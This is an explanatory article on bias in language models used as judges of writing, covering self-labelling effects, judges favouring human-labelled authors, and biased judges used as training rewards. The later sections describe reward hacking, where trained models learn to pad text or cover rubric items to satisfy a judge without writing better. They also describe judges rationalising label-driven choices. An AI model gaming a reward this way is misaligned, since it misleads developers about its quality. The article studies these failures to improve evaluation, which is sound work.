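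The judges may do better with ordinary stories than with scrambled ones, so the failure doesn't make all their creativity ratings worthless. Adding a few scrambled stories to a test takes almost no work, and if the judge rates them highly, the researcher can change the question before relying on its scores.

The study does not measure self-preference directly, because no judge evaluated stories from its own model family. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so a judge that seemed to favour unpredictable stories might have been favouring stories by better-trained models.

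Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to solve this second problem by raising one Zephyr model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 so that it would write less predictably. The higher-temperature story was less predictable than the ordinary one in 19 of 20 pairs, but the change also made the stories less coherent. In a blind reading of four pairs, the two researchers rated all four ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the higher-temperature ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. In one higher-temperature story, a map shows a river that, in the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". A judge that marks down unpredictable stories may therefore be marking down stories that don't make sense, as a careful reader would.

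### What an author's name changes

In the experiments so far, the judges did not know who the author was. Chae and colleagues also tried telling the judges, sometimes falsely, that a set of story ideas was "your own selection" or had been chosen by "another language model". The same set scored 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own choice. All ten judges showed this effect, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

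The result partly held for research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so such labels evidently don't just make a judge more generous.

Judges also respond to whether they think the author is human. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of those styles. 556 people and 13 models then chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version matched the style better, with no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

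| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. The effect was similar when the researchers replaced the labels with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by themselves and by one another, and the labels still made a 25.8-point difference.

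The models' explanations changed along with their choices. Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's version in Cockney dialect as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was correctly labelled, but called it "more natural and less forced" when it was labelled as human-written.

One of the styles, the lipogram, had to avoid the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4's lipogram broke the rule nine times. The models chose it in 29% of runs when it was labelled as written by an AI and in 64% when it was labelled as written by a person. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the AI label (39%), though only about 30 people saw each version. Models process tokens, not letters, so they may have missed the mistakes and relied on the label.

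Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, found the same preference with whole stories. ChatGPT wrote three stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl, and four models filled in 3,600 questionnaires about them. Asked whether a story could win a literary prize, the models gave an average score of 3.09 out of 5 when the prompt named a human author, 2.71 when it named a human and an AI together, and 2.35 when it named an AI. The models also rated the "human" stories as more beautiful, at 5.34 out of 7 compared with 4.92.

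The label made little difference to answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a story contained violence, and may matter most where the text leaves more room for opinion. Rospocher and colleagues used only three stories and fairly small or old models. Also, 100 questionnaires from the same model about the same story are not equivalent to answers from 100 readers.

These results can fit together, since a model may rate its own work above another model's and still rate human work above both. They also show that a judge can seem to favour itself or to be prejudiced against itself, depending on which author's name it sees. The judge uses that name as a premise, and the name may be false.

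The simplest precaution is to remove the writers' names. That is harder when a model reviews a draft it has just written, because the conversation shows who wrote it. A user can paste the draft into a new conversation without saying where it came from, but the model may still favour the draft's style.

### When verdicts become training rewards

A biased verdict does more damage when developers use it as a reward than when someone reads it once. In a common method, a model writes several versions of a text, a judge scores them, and training makes the versions with above-average scores more likely. If the judge gives a clear paragraph 6 and a padded one 8, the model learns to pad. Over thousands of such comparisons, even a slight preference can affect the model's writing in general.

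In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta removed a section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from high-quality research papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged the results, and chose the model-written section over the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped to create, they chose the model-written section every time.

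This is partly because the rubrics listed claims, methods and results from the paper that a section should mention. A good abstract deliberately leaves most of these out, but the models tended to write a short version of the whole paper, which met more of the criteria.

This differs from self-preference because a judge can reward these habits in any model's writing. A company may therefore gain little by using a rival's model as the judge instead of its own. The study assumed that the published sections were better and did not ask independent readers to confirm it, so the models may have been right in some comparisons, though it is much less likely that they were right in all of them.

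Li and colleagues then fitted the rubrics to expert writing:

1. A model follows general instructions to write a rubric for the missing section.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the published section and a model's section.
3. Another model looks at the cases where the published section lost and revises the instructions.

They repeated these steps seven times, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as both writer and judge. On papers not used in the process, the average score of the published sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The later rubrics gave higher scores to sections that were selective and concise and didn't repeat the rest of the paper.

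Li and colleagues chose the rubrics for favouring human writing, so the reversal alone doesn't show that the rubrics measure quality. They might only measure some harmless habit of human authors. Stronger evidence is that the rubrics also separated good human writing from bad to some extent. The published sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the paper was well written, by 0.95 when it was average and by 0.37 when it was poor.

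Training on the new rubrics showed that a model can quickly learn to satisfy a judge. On a scale where the published sections score 10, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 8.1 to 11.0 on the first set of rubrics. The same training lowered its score from 10.4 to 7.0 on a second set, which targeted faults that the trained model still had, so it had got worse at something the first set missed. Further training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4.

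Li and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to continue stories from old books, many of them by prize-winning authors. Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude 5 Opus at 6.8. This is weak evidence that Qwen writes better fiction than Claude, because the test used the kind of rubric that Qwen had trained on and Claude had not.

The blind comparisons are more convincing because the readers' opinions were not used in training. Readers preferred the trained model's story to the original model's in 19 of 20 cases, and its paper sections in 16 of 18. But the readers were the researchers, and they compared the trained model only with the original, whose stories contained similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

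A good rubric also needs a capable judge. As the judge, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred Muse Spark's stories and Wikipedia sections to the human ones, even with the fitted rubrics. Stronger judges using the same rubrics preferred the human writing. Developers can check a judge for this problem before training begins by giving it unlabelled expert and model-written texts and seeing which it prefers. Once training has started, they also need readers or tests that play no part in the reward, because a rising score may only mean that the model has learned the judge's preferences.
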